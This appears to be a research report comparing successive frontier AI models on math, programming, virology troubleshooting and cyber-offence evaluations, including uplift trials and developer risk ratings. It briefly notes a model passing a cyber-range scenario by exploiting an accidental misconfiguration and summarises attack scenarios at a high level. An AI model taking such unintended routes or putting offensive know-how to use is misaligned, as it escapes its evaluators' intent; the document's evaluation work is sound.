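Epoch AI then published the details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch was still finalising this set in January 2025, so it could not yet use the set to check o3's score. OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure was accurate but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

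No one has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, but access can help a developer in other ways, such as by showing which settings or training material work best on the test. Some later evidence suggests that any such advantage was small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from October 2025, solved eight of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in two runs. It solved three of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and five of the 20 whose solutions OpenAI could not see. If access had helped much, we would expect the opposite pattern. But these are small numbers from a later model on harder problems, so they are weak evidence about the o3 preview.

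### A general model against a specialised one

OpenAI also tested whether o3, a general model, could beat a system it had built for programming contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares o1, the specialised o1-ioi and early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved during training). On Codeforces, the o3 checkpoint reached a rating of 2,724, higher than 99.8% of human contestants, compared with 1,673 for o1 and 2,214 for o1-ioi at its best. The 510-point lead over o1-ioi gives the o3 checkpoint odds of about 19 to one of finishing ahead.

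The other comparison used the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Contestants have ten hours for six problems and may submit up to 50 programs for each. OpenAI's engineers split every problem into its subtasks and had o1-ioi write 10,000 candidate programs per subtask. They ran the candidates on 256 test inputs generated by the model, grouped those with identical outputs, and ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and other checks. With this method o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 randomly chosen candidates per problem would have earned 156.

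A later o3 checkpoint scored 396 under the same limit of 50 submissions, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi had needed 10,000 submissions per problem to match gold-medal performance. OpenAI also used a much simpler selection method for o3, generating 1,024 programs for each whole problem and submitting the 50 that had taken the most computation. OpenAI ran the o3 test after the contest, but reports that the checkpoint's training cut-off was before the contest and that a search found no sign of the problems in the training data.

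o3 had learned to do for itself some of what the engineers had built into o1-ioi. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs on small cases. OpenAI says that this strategy emerged from reinforcement learning and that nobody designed it.

A developer can therefore produce a large jump in one field without building a special system for it. Such jumps are harder to anticipate, because an outsider who watches only for specialised systems would miss them. The comparison does not isolate the cause, however, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, and a general model's training may still include a lot of programming. The gains also extended beyond contests to SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to existing software. An o3 checkpoint scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on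 that test, whereas o1 had gained only 8.6 over o1-preview.

### The average step

Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 on the ECI and the released o3 at 147.1. This overall gain of 4.4 points is close to the 4.6 expected from the trend for reasoning models over the four months between Epoch's release dates for the two models.

The released o3's gain over o1 on ARC-AGI-1 roughly matches its gain in general ability, so there is no hidden step. With the benchmark's slope of 0.21, the rise from 32% to 53% equals about 4 index points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way if both models took the same 100 puzzles. The o3 preview's two scores equal gains of 9 and 13 index points over o1. If the preview had the same general ability as the released model, the hidden step was about 5 points in one run and 9 in the other.

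The preview may have been stronger overall, but Epoch has no ECI score for it. The closest substitute is GPQA Diamond, the science test. According to software developer Simon Willison's live notes on the announcement, OpenAI's chart showed a rise from 78.0% for o1 to 87.7% for o3. That rise is 0.7 log-odds, which converts to between 3 and 9 index points using the slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML. At the upper end, the hidden step in the smaller ARC-AGI-1 run would disappear.

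FrontierMath is the better candidate for a jump that was still present in the released o3. Over the same range of slopes, the released model's gain of 1.7 log-odds equals 8 to 21 index points, which is 4 to 17 more than the average step. But the starting score of 2% is the best result of any earlier model, not necessarily o1's, and Epoch obtained its first results with different code. If o1 would have scored 4% under the later conditions, the gain would be only 5 to 12 points and could be barely larger than the average step.

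## Troubleshooting biology experiments, from GPT-4o to the models of 2026

In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 scored 18 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on a test about why virology experiments fail. By April 2026, two models had outscored every virologist who took a harder version of the test. The gains were smaller on other tests of the same skill, and in November 2025 the best models still scored below the median expert on one of them.

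Developers test models on failed experiments because finding the fault takes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. A published protocol lists the steps, but a researcher who gets stuck usually asks a colleague who has made the same mistake. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, this knowledge is found in lab meetings and hallway conversations. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, points out that good troubleshooting advice can speed up vaccine research but can also help someone misuse a virus. Developers therefore use troubleshooting tests to judge whether a model could help people make biological weapons.

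### The Virology Capabilities Test

Each question in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) describes a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions. The virologists SecureBio recruited averaged nearly six years of research experience. Other experts reviewed each question, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image.

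In the standard version, the solver must select all the correct answers to earn the point. This rule can turn a modest advantage into a large one. If each question lists five statements and a solver judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 24% of the questions right. With 85% accuracy per statement, it gets 44%.

These two results are close to the actual scores of the human experts and o3. When SecureBio tested virologists on questions from their own areas of expertise, they averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. The official answers are the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected, so their low average does not mean that they are bad at their jobs.

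| Model | Released or tested | VCT score | Experts outperformed | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 26.9% | – | TIME |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% | – | Anthropic |
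| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% | – | Anthropic |

The June 2024 score comes from TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, and the two Claude scores from 2026 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports the highest score among several versions of each model and gives its models search tools in knowledge tests, while SecureBio averages at least ten runs. These differences in testing may explain the 5-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

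Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median virologist in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. By April 2025, all but one of the leading models scored above the expert average, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. A year later, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outperformed all the experts, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before.

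The largest published gain between adjacent models was from GPT-4o to o1. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that o1 scored 59% on 350 SecureBio questions, 18 points above GPT-4o's score of about 41%. These scores come from an easier format in which the solver picks a single answer, so they do not belong in the table. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the average human score on this set as 40%, which is about level with GPT-4o and well below o1.

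In log-odds, o1 gained 0.7 over GPT-4o, the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 0.3 over the first, and Claude Mythos Preview gained 0.4 over Opus 4.6. These gains are only loosely comparable because the formats differ. TIME reports that GPT-4.5, which unlike o1 was not trained by OpenAI to reason at length, also beat GPT-4o, by almost 10 points on the VCT.

The gain from o1 to o3 is less certain. eWeek lists a score of 35.4% for an earlier OpenAI model that it does not clearly identify. If that model was o1, then o3 gained 8.4 points, or 0.35 log-odds. At WeirdML's slope, this equals about 4 index points, the same as o3's gain on the ECI.

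### Was the gain larger than the average step?

o1's virology gain of 0.7 log-odds was large for the field, but it falls short of the 1.1 to 2.9 that o1's rise on the ECI would predict.

Lucky guesses may explain some of the shortfall, because they raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's. If random guessing would earn 25% on the single-answer questions, the scores corrected for guessing are about 21% for GPT-4o and 45% for o1. The gain would be 1.1 log-odds, at the bottom of the expected range. On this evidence, the average step does not understate o1's progress in virology, unless the virology test has a shallower slope than WeirdML.

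VCT scores have since risen more slowly than the average. From o3 to GPT-5.5, the ECI rose by 11.6 points in about a year. Even at WeirdML's shallow slope, that would correspond to a gain of 0.9 log-odds, but the VCT score rose by only 0.3. Models may have improved less in virology than elsewhere, or the highest achievable score on the test may be well below 100%. SecureBio observed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the official answers. If faulty questions limited the highest achievable score to 70%, the gain would be 0.55 log-odds, still below the average step.

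Different versions of the test add to the uncertainty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, uses 279 questions instead of 322, leaving out those with images. Experts scored 21.1% on this subset, almost the same as on the full test, so images do not seem to explain why people find the questions hard.

### Other troubleshooting tests

OpenAI has used several other tests of the same skill. Each ProtocolQA question is based on a common published protocol with a serious error introduced. The question describes the failed result, and the test-taker has to say how to fix the procedure. FutureHouse, a research organisation, wrote ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test, and OpenAI made 108 of the questions open-ended. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the expert scores. BioLP-Bench has a similar format.

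OpenAI also worked with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents, to write a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. Some of its questions have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. For the newer TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories, altering any that came from publications, and then wrote three questions about errors in each. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score as its threshold.

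The table combines the results for o1 with those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a programming model, but OpenAI tested it on biology too.

| Test | Expert scores | o1's gain over GPT-4o | Results in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | 40% with one answer to select, 22.1% with several | 18 points | all models above the experts |
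| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 42% median, 54% consensus | 8 points | all models below the median |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% average | 13–14 points | – |
| Tacit-knowledge set | 57% median, 80% consensus | – | 77% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | – | 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with refusals counted as successes |

o1's gains range from 8 to 18 points, but some of this spread could be chance. ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so a gain of 8 points is about nine questions. By the same rough method as for GPQA, the 95% margin is about 12 points either way on that gain and about 7 on the virology gain, so the numbers do not rule out equal gains on the two tests.

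The further training between o1-preview and o1 did not help much with troubleshooting. OpenAI found that the two models performed similarly on ProtocolQA, that o1-preview was slightly better on BioLP-Bench, and that o1 was only slightly better on a set of 50 open-ended questions about tacit knowledge. In competition mathematics, o1 scored 30 points higher than o1-preview. This contrast fits o1's small gain on the biology questions in GPQA and suggests that longer reasoning helps less when a problem depends mainly on knowing what tends to go wrong.

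Comparisons with experts vary even more than the gains. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nearly matched the expert consensus on the tacit-knowledge set but scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. One might expect the reverse, since ProtocolQA uses published procedures that models may have seen in training. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) question whether ProtocolQA's artificial errors resemble real ones. They also point out that a person with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

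The expert scores also aren't equivalent. The 22.1% on the VCT is the average for individual experts, while the 80% on the tacit-knowledge set is the score of a consensus of experts. Depending on which is used, one could accurately say that models overtook experts in early 2024 or that they had not quite done so by the end of 2025.

A model may also refuse to answer a question that looks dangerous, which lowers its score without showing that it lacks the knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculates scores that count every refusal as a success. With this adjustment, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored above the 80% consensus on the tacit-knowledge set and had the highest score on TroubleshootingBench. Without it, the general model GPT-5.1 scored highest on that benchmark.

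SecureBio handles refusals differently, scoring a model only on the questions it answers. This can inflate the score of a model that refuses often, because the questions it does answer may be easier. In SecureBio's April 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions on very rare expert knowledge. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 57.2% on the questions it answered but refused about 16% of the set. If refusals had counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 would have scored about 48%, placing it below GPT-5.5 instead of above it.

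### Results from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute wrote its own open-ended questions about common problems in biology and chemistry experiments and used language models to grade the answers. A model first outperformed the experts in mid-2024. By late 2025 every leading model did, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. The experts scored 44% in biology, so the best model's score there was about 83%.

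Models reached expert level at other laboratory skills later. The institute scores written protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of these protocols worked. Models overtook the experts only in mid-2025 at answering questions with photographs like those a novice might send to an expert. Until shortly before then, the models' answers had been far worse than a PhD student's advice.

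This order suggests that performance in biology improved in several unequal steps over more than a year rather than in one jump. However, the institute's graphs show the best result so far without naming the models. A steep rise could come from one model improving sharply on its direct predecessor or from a different developer taking the lead, so the graphs cannot be used to measure the jump between successive models.

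### Anthropic's safeguard decision for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, three months after Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic designed this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" after continued improvements in the relevant knowledge and skills. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional.

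If a model is already close to the point where its developer can no longer rule out a risk, an ordinary improvement in the next model can be enough to trigger stricter safeguards. Opus 4's stricter safeguards are therefore weak evidence that it was much better at biology than Sonnet 3.7.

One of Anthropic's ten biology evaluations of Opus 4 was an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance over what they can do with other tools. Participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, which served as the baseline. Anthropic considered a fivefold improvement on this baseline to be a sign of significant additional risk.

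Ho and Berg point out that five times 25% is 125%, so no model could have reached the threshold if the maximum score was 100%. Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the grading criteria. A written plan also omits the physical skills and equipment that many sceptics see as the real obstacle. Ho and Berg still think Anthropic was largely justified in activating the protections, because the existing tests made the risk plausible and could not rule it out.

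### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether high scores lead to practical success. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The other 76 had only the internet.

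The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions.

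With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a substantial harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

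Participants used models including o3, which scored about twice the experts' average on the VCT. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may have been unable to draw out this ability. Experts write the VCT questions, and they know which details matter and use the right terms, but a beginner may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer. Forty percent of the model group never gave a model an image to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching.

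The UK AI Security Institute reports more encouraging results for novices. In its studies, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with access to models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The two findings are compatible, since a person can write a correct procedure and still fail to carry it out. But the institute also reports that novices in its laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in the cell-growing task, the only task they checked. Any such relationship may arise because more determined people both ask more questions and work harder at the bench.

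### Stronger models in 2026

VCT scores alone give limited support to the objection that the trial's models are out of date. o3 was already almost 22 points above the experts when the trial took place, and GPT-5.5 added only another 8. If that lead brought novices no clear benefit, another 8 points seem unlikely to transform their results. However, models could become more useful in ways the VCT does not measure, such as by guiding a beginner through a long procedure without being asked the right questions. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

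Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview include a trial closer to practical work. PhD biologists with no background in biological weapons or defence against them had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, and the 10 who used its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6.

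This step looks substantial partly because Opus 4.6 had done worse than the older Claude Opus 4.5, whose users averaged 5.6 failures in an earlier trial. Participants in that trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped them. Mythos Preview's users averaged only 1.3 fewer failures than Opus 4.5's. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6.

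Mythos Preview's gains on Anthropic's automated tests were also uneven. It scored 9.1 points higher than Opus 4.6 on VCT but gained only 2 and 3 points on two longer virology tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had already scored 79% and 91%. In the protocol trial, Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and the Mythos Preview group averaged more than twice that many. Anthropic concluded that the new model was more capable than its predecessors but that its profile was "effectively similar" for assessing the risk from known biological weapons.

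## From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in capture-the-flag challenges

On November 19, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks. It solved 76% of OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 27% for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives these figures as an example of how fast AI is improving in cybersecurity. But two outside evaluators tested the model and found little or no improvement over GPT-5.

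GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, came between the two models and scored 50%. The total rise is 2.1 log-odds, about half of it from GPT-5 to GPT-5-Codex and half from GPT-5-Codex to Codex-Max. OpenAI also released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex shortly before Codex-Max, so the second half of the rise may have come from more than one release.

### OpenAI's three security tests

OpenAI chose publicly available challenges for its CTF set, and an in-house expert judged which ones needed professional skills. They include attacking web applications, finding flaws in compiled programs and breaking encryption. Each requires at least two linked exploitation steps. The model works on a Linux machine with common hacking tools. Because the challenges are public, a model may have seen some solutions in training, and the system card describes no check for this.

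OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). It does not explain how it chooses the 12. If it averaged over every possible group of 12, one success in 16 attempts would earn 75% of the credit. If it picked the best group, one success would earn full credit.

A model can score well on pass@12 while failing most of its attempts. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, a pass@12 score of 27% would mean a 2.6% chance of success per attempt, and a score of 76% would mean 11%. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so the true single-attempt rates are higher, but OpenAI does not publish them.

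CVE-Bench, the second test, uses pass@1, so repeated attempts cannot explain a gain. The model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing the source code or a description of the flaws. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges because it had trouble setting up the rest. The score rose from 53% for an earlier OpenAI model to 80% for Codex-Max, a difference of about nine challenges. The gain is 1.3 log-odds, plus or minus about 1.1 by the same rough method used for GPQA.

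The third test is a cyber range with several scenarios. Four models attempted these four:

| Scenario | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1 | Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Command and Control | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Simple Privilege Escalation | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Azure SSRF | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Online Retailer | fail | fail | fail | pass |

Azure SSRF requires the model to exploit a web application, steal valid login credentials and change the rules that control access to other systems. Online Retailer requires it to attack a database, move between machines and collect data. Codex-Max was the first model to pass either one. It also attempted four new scenarios, passing two and failing one. OpenAI recorded the fourth as partial because the model exploited an accidental misconfiguration.

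A pass requires only one success in 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of completing a scenario in each trial would pass it 56% of the time, so a change from fail to pass can result from luck or a small gain in reliability. Two such changes are better evidence of improvement than one, but they don't show how often Codex-Max succeeded.

### Working across several context windows

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long task, the window fills up with the model's reasoning, the commands it runs and their output. Compaction lets the model continue past this limit. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) explains that when a session approaches the limit, the model prunes the history to its most important parts and continues in a fresh window. It repeats this until it finishes the task. Codex-Max was the first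 model OpenAI trained to work this way, and OpenAI has seen it work on one task for more than 24 hours.

Compaction is useful in hacking because the work is often a long search with many dead ends. A solver tries an input, reads the error message, tries something else, and may run hundreds of commands before finding a flaw. Many of these commands produce long logs, which can fill the model's context window before the search succeeds. Compaction lets the model discard the logs but keep a note of what it has already ruled out.

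OpenAI let Codex-Max use up to ten context windows in its tests, and named the model's better handling of long tasks as one of the main causes of its gain in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Fouad Matin gave the same explanation in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). He added that any defended network would catch this kind of brute-force attack "pretty easily". OpenAI's test range had no such defences, so the model could run a long and noisy search without being caught.

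Compaction cannot explain the whole rise from 27% to 76%, because GPT-5-Codex had already reached 50% before OpenAI trained any model to use compaction. Its share of the remaining gain is unknown because OpenAI has not published a result for Codex-Max limited to a single context window.

### Irregular's and METR's results

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gave Codex-Max challenges in attacking networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. The system card compares the results with GPT-5's:

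| Difficulty | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Irregular described Codex-Max's offensive abilities as similar to GPT-5's or slightly lower. A difference of three challenges could easily be chance, but chance is a poor explanation for the lack of improvement. If Codex-Max had improved by 2.1 log-odds on Irregular's medium challenges, as it had on OpenAI's CTFs, it should have solved about 16 of the 17.

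METR estimated Codex-Max's time horizon using 170 software tasks, some of them in cybersecurity. The time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Codex-Max's was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (2 hours 15 minutes in OpenAI's system card). The 95% interval for Codex-Max runs from 75 minutes to almost six hours, but METR points out that much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models alike, so the comparison is more reliable than the interval suggests.

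METR called the improvement on trend because it fell between two earlier trend lines, one with the time horizon doubling every seven months and the other every four. The gain over GPT-5 was small. The horizon grew by 18%, equal to less than two months of progress even at the slower rate, although the two releases were more than three months apart.

METR's result is compatible with a large gain in hacking, since most of its tasks test other software skills. But if better long-horizon work had caused the gain, we would expect some improvement on METR's longest tasks. METR gave Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. It also ran the model on two projects that would each take a programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at both, including some by an early checkpoint. GPT-5 had also failed at both.

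### A missed ability or a gain specific to OpenAI's tests

One explanation is that the gain was real but the outside testers failed to elicit it. According to OpenAI, Irregular and METR may not have made full use of compaction. Irregular had software for it but too little time to experiment. METR had about ten days between first access and its draft report. Two days before the draft, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint it was testing, and METR reran its evaluations.

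Irregular's next test supports this explanation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports Irregular's results for GPT-5.2-Codex, which was released a month after Codex-Max and this time tested with automatic compaction. It succeeded 79% of the time in attacking networks and 80% in finding and exploiting flaws. Codex-Max had scored 37% and 41%, even though its test included easy challenges and the new one did not. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI saw only an incremental improvement between the two models. The better set-up is therefore a plausible reason for much of the difference in Irregular's results, but Irregular did not rerun Codex-Max under the new conditions.

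The other explanation is that the gain was largely specific to OpenAI's challenges and the software around them. METR's attempts to use compaction support this. A simple program with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than METR's usual software, and the time horizon fell below an hour with OpenAI's Codex software. However, METR could not run these comparisons on exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that Codex suits a different way of working. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, also tried compaction on its longer tasks. Performance improved slightly overall but got worse in some settings.

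The timing also counts against the first explanation. Half of the rise on OpenAI's CTFs came with GPT-5-Codex, which was not trained in compaction. If that half reflected a general improvement in hacking, Codex-Max should have beaten GPT-5 in Irregular's test even without compaction, but it did not.

GPT-5's low starting score may partly explain the jump. GPT-5 outperformed about 90% of the human teams in two live CTF contests in 2025, but scored only 27% on OpenAI's set. This suggests that OpenAI's challenges were much harder or that its set-up held GPT-5 back. If the set-up held GPT-5 back, some of the later gain would have come from Codex models being better suited to it. This is a guess, because the contests used different challenges and software.

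The two explanations could both be partly right. Codex-Max may have become much better at long searches without becoming much better at the individual steps of an attack. OpenAI's tests favored long searches because they allowed up to ten windows and many attempts. An uneven improvement like this would fit Irregular's first result, but the published tests are not enough to confirm it.

### Results for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex

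The next two Codex models kept or extended the gain on OpenAI's tests. The range results below come from the later of the two system cards, which compares all three models on the same 15 scenarios.

| Model | Professional CTFs | CVE-Bench | Range scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 76% | 80% | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | higher than Codex-Max | 87% | 8 of 15 |
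| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex's CTF result as a third jump, after those of GPT-5-Codex and Codex-Max. Both later models also passed the Azure SSRF and Online Retailer scenarios, so Codex-Max's passes were probably not luck.

Results on other scenarios were less stable. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two that Codex-Max had passed, and GPT-5.3-Codex then passed both. On a scenario called Leaked Token, OpenAI listed Codex-Max's result as partial in November and as a fail in December. In February, it again listed a fail in its table but counted the result as a success in the text. There are only 15 scenarios, and a model passes one if it succeeds in any of 16 trials, so a difference of one or two passes is weak evidence of a change in capability.

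GPT-5.3-Codex made a clearer advance. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, identify its flaw and exploit that flaw to take over the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. It was also the first to pass Medium Command and Control, in which the attacker must work through an unreliable connection to another machine. Codex-Max had failed that scenario in November.

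Outside tests still ranked the models differently from OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular tested the new model with compaction and reran its challenges on two older ones. The general model GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded 100% of the time in attacking networks, against 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also did better at finding and exploiting flaws (80% against 72%) and equally well at evasion. On OpenAI's range, however, it had passed 47% of the scenarios, against 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

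The models ran in different software, which may explain some of this. Retesting alone also changed the scores. GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate in attacking networks fell from 79% in December to 68% in the rerun. These results make it likely that Irregular's first test underestimated what OpenAI's models could do, but they do not confirm that Codex-Max improved on GPT-5 by as much as OpenAI's CTF score implies.

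### The average step

Epoch AI has no ECI score for Codex-Max, GPT-5-Codex or GPT-5.2-Codex. The closest substitute is GPT-5.1, the general model that OpenAI released six days before Codex-Max. It scored 149.6, slightly below GPT-5's 150.0. On trend, it would have gained almost 4 points. Codex-Max may have been stronger than GPT-5.1, but it probably wasn't much stronger than GPT-5.2, which scored 153.3 in December. On that assumption, Codex-Max's overall gain over GPT-5 was between about 0 and 3 points.

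Codex-Max's other results also suggest a moderate gain. On PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce machine-learning research, GPT-5 scored 24% and Codex-Max 40%. Across 30 machine-learning competitions, the share in which the model earned at least a bronze medal rose from 8% to 17%. These gains are 0.7 and 0.9 log-odds, less than half the CTF gain. Compared with GPT-5.1-Codex, its most recent predecessor, Codex-Max gained 0.2 log-odds on SWE-bench Verified and 0.7 on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs. Even these figures may overstate the improvement, since OpenAI ran Codex-Max at a higher reasoning setting.

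If the CTF slope lies between those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the CTF gain since GPT-5 equals 10 to 27 index points. The hidden step would then be 7 to 27 points, spread over several releases. This estimate depends on OpenAI's pass@12 scores and on an assumed slope, since nobody has published one for OpenAI's CTF set. Irregular's first results imply no hidden step.

### OpenAI's risk rating

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, a model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI requires strong results on all three of its tests but does not consider them sufficient, because the tests leave out active defenders and much of the disorder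 of real networks.

Codex-Max fell short on consistency. It failed about a fifth of its attempts on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of security flaws that OpenAI's experts consider relatively straightforward. OpenAI argues that even occasional mistakes would prevent large-scale attacks if they kept recurring. The company's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating. It also recommended harder tests, faster investment in safeguards, better elicitation in external testing, and a review of whether the framework overlooks other ways to cause harm.

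In December, OpenAI announced that it would prepare for each new model as though it could be High. It first applied the rating to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, after the model had passed the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could do what the definition describes. Irregular had found one reason for doubt, reporting in its *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on single challenges but solved none of the scenarios in a test of long, multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them either.

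## From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview in exploiting software flaws

On April 7, 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public, largely because of its hacking abilities. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 gained at least partial control of the program in 15% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 84%. Gains were also very large in other tests of exploiting known flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less certain. General ability also rose faster than usual, by Anthropic's own index.

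### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that may let an attacker do something the program should prevent. Researchers find flaws by reading or testing the code. To exploit a flaw, an attacker has to use it to gain something, such as the ability to run any code on someone else's computer. Many flaws only crash the program and are very hard to use for anything more. To attack through an unknown flaw, someone must both find and exploit it, whereas a defender can repair a flaw without exploiting it.

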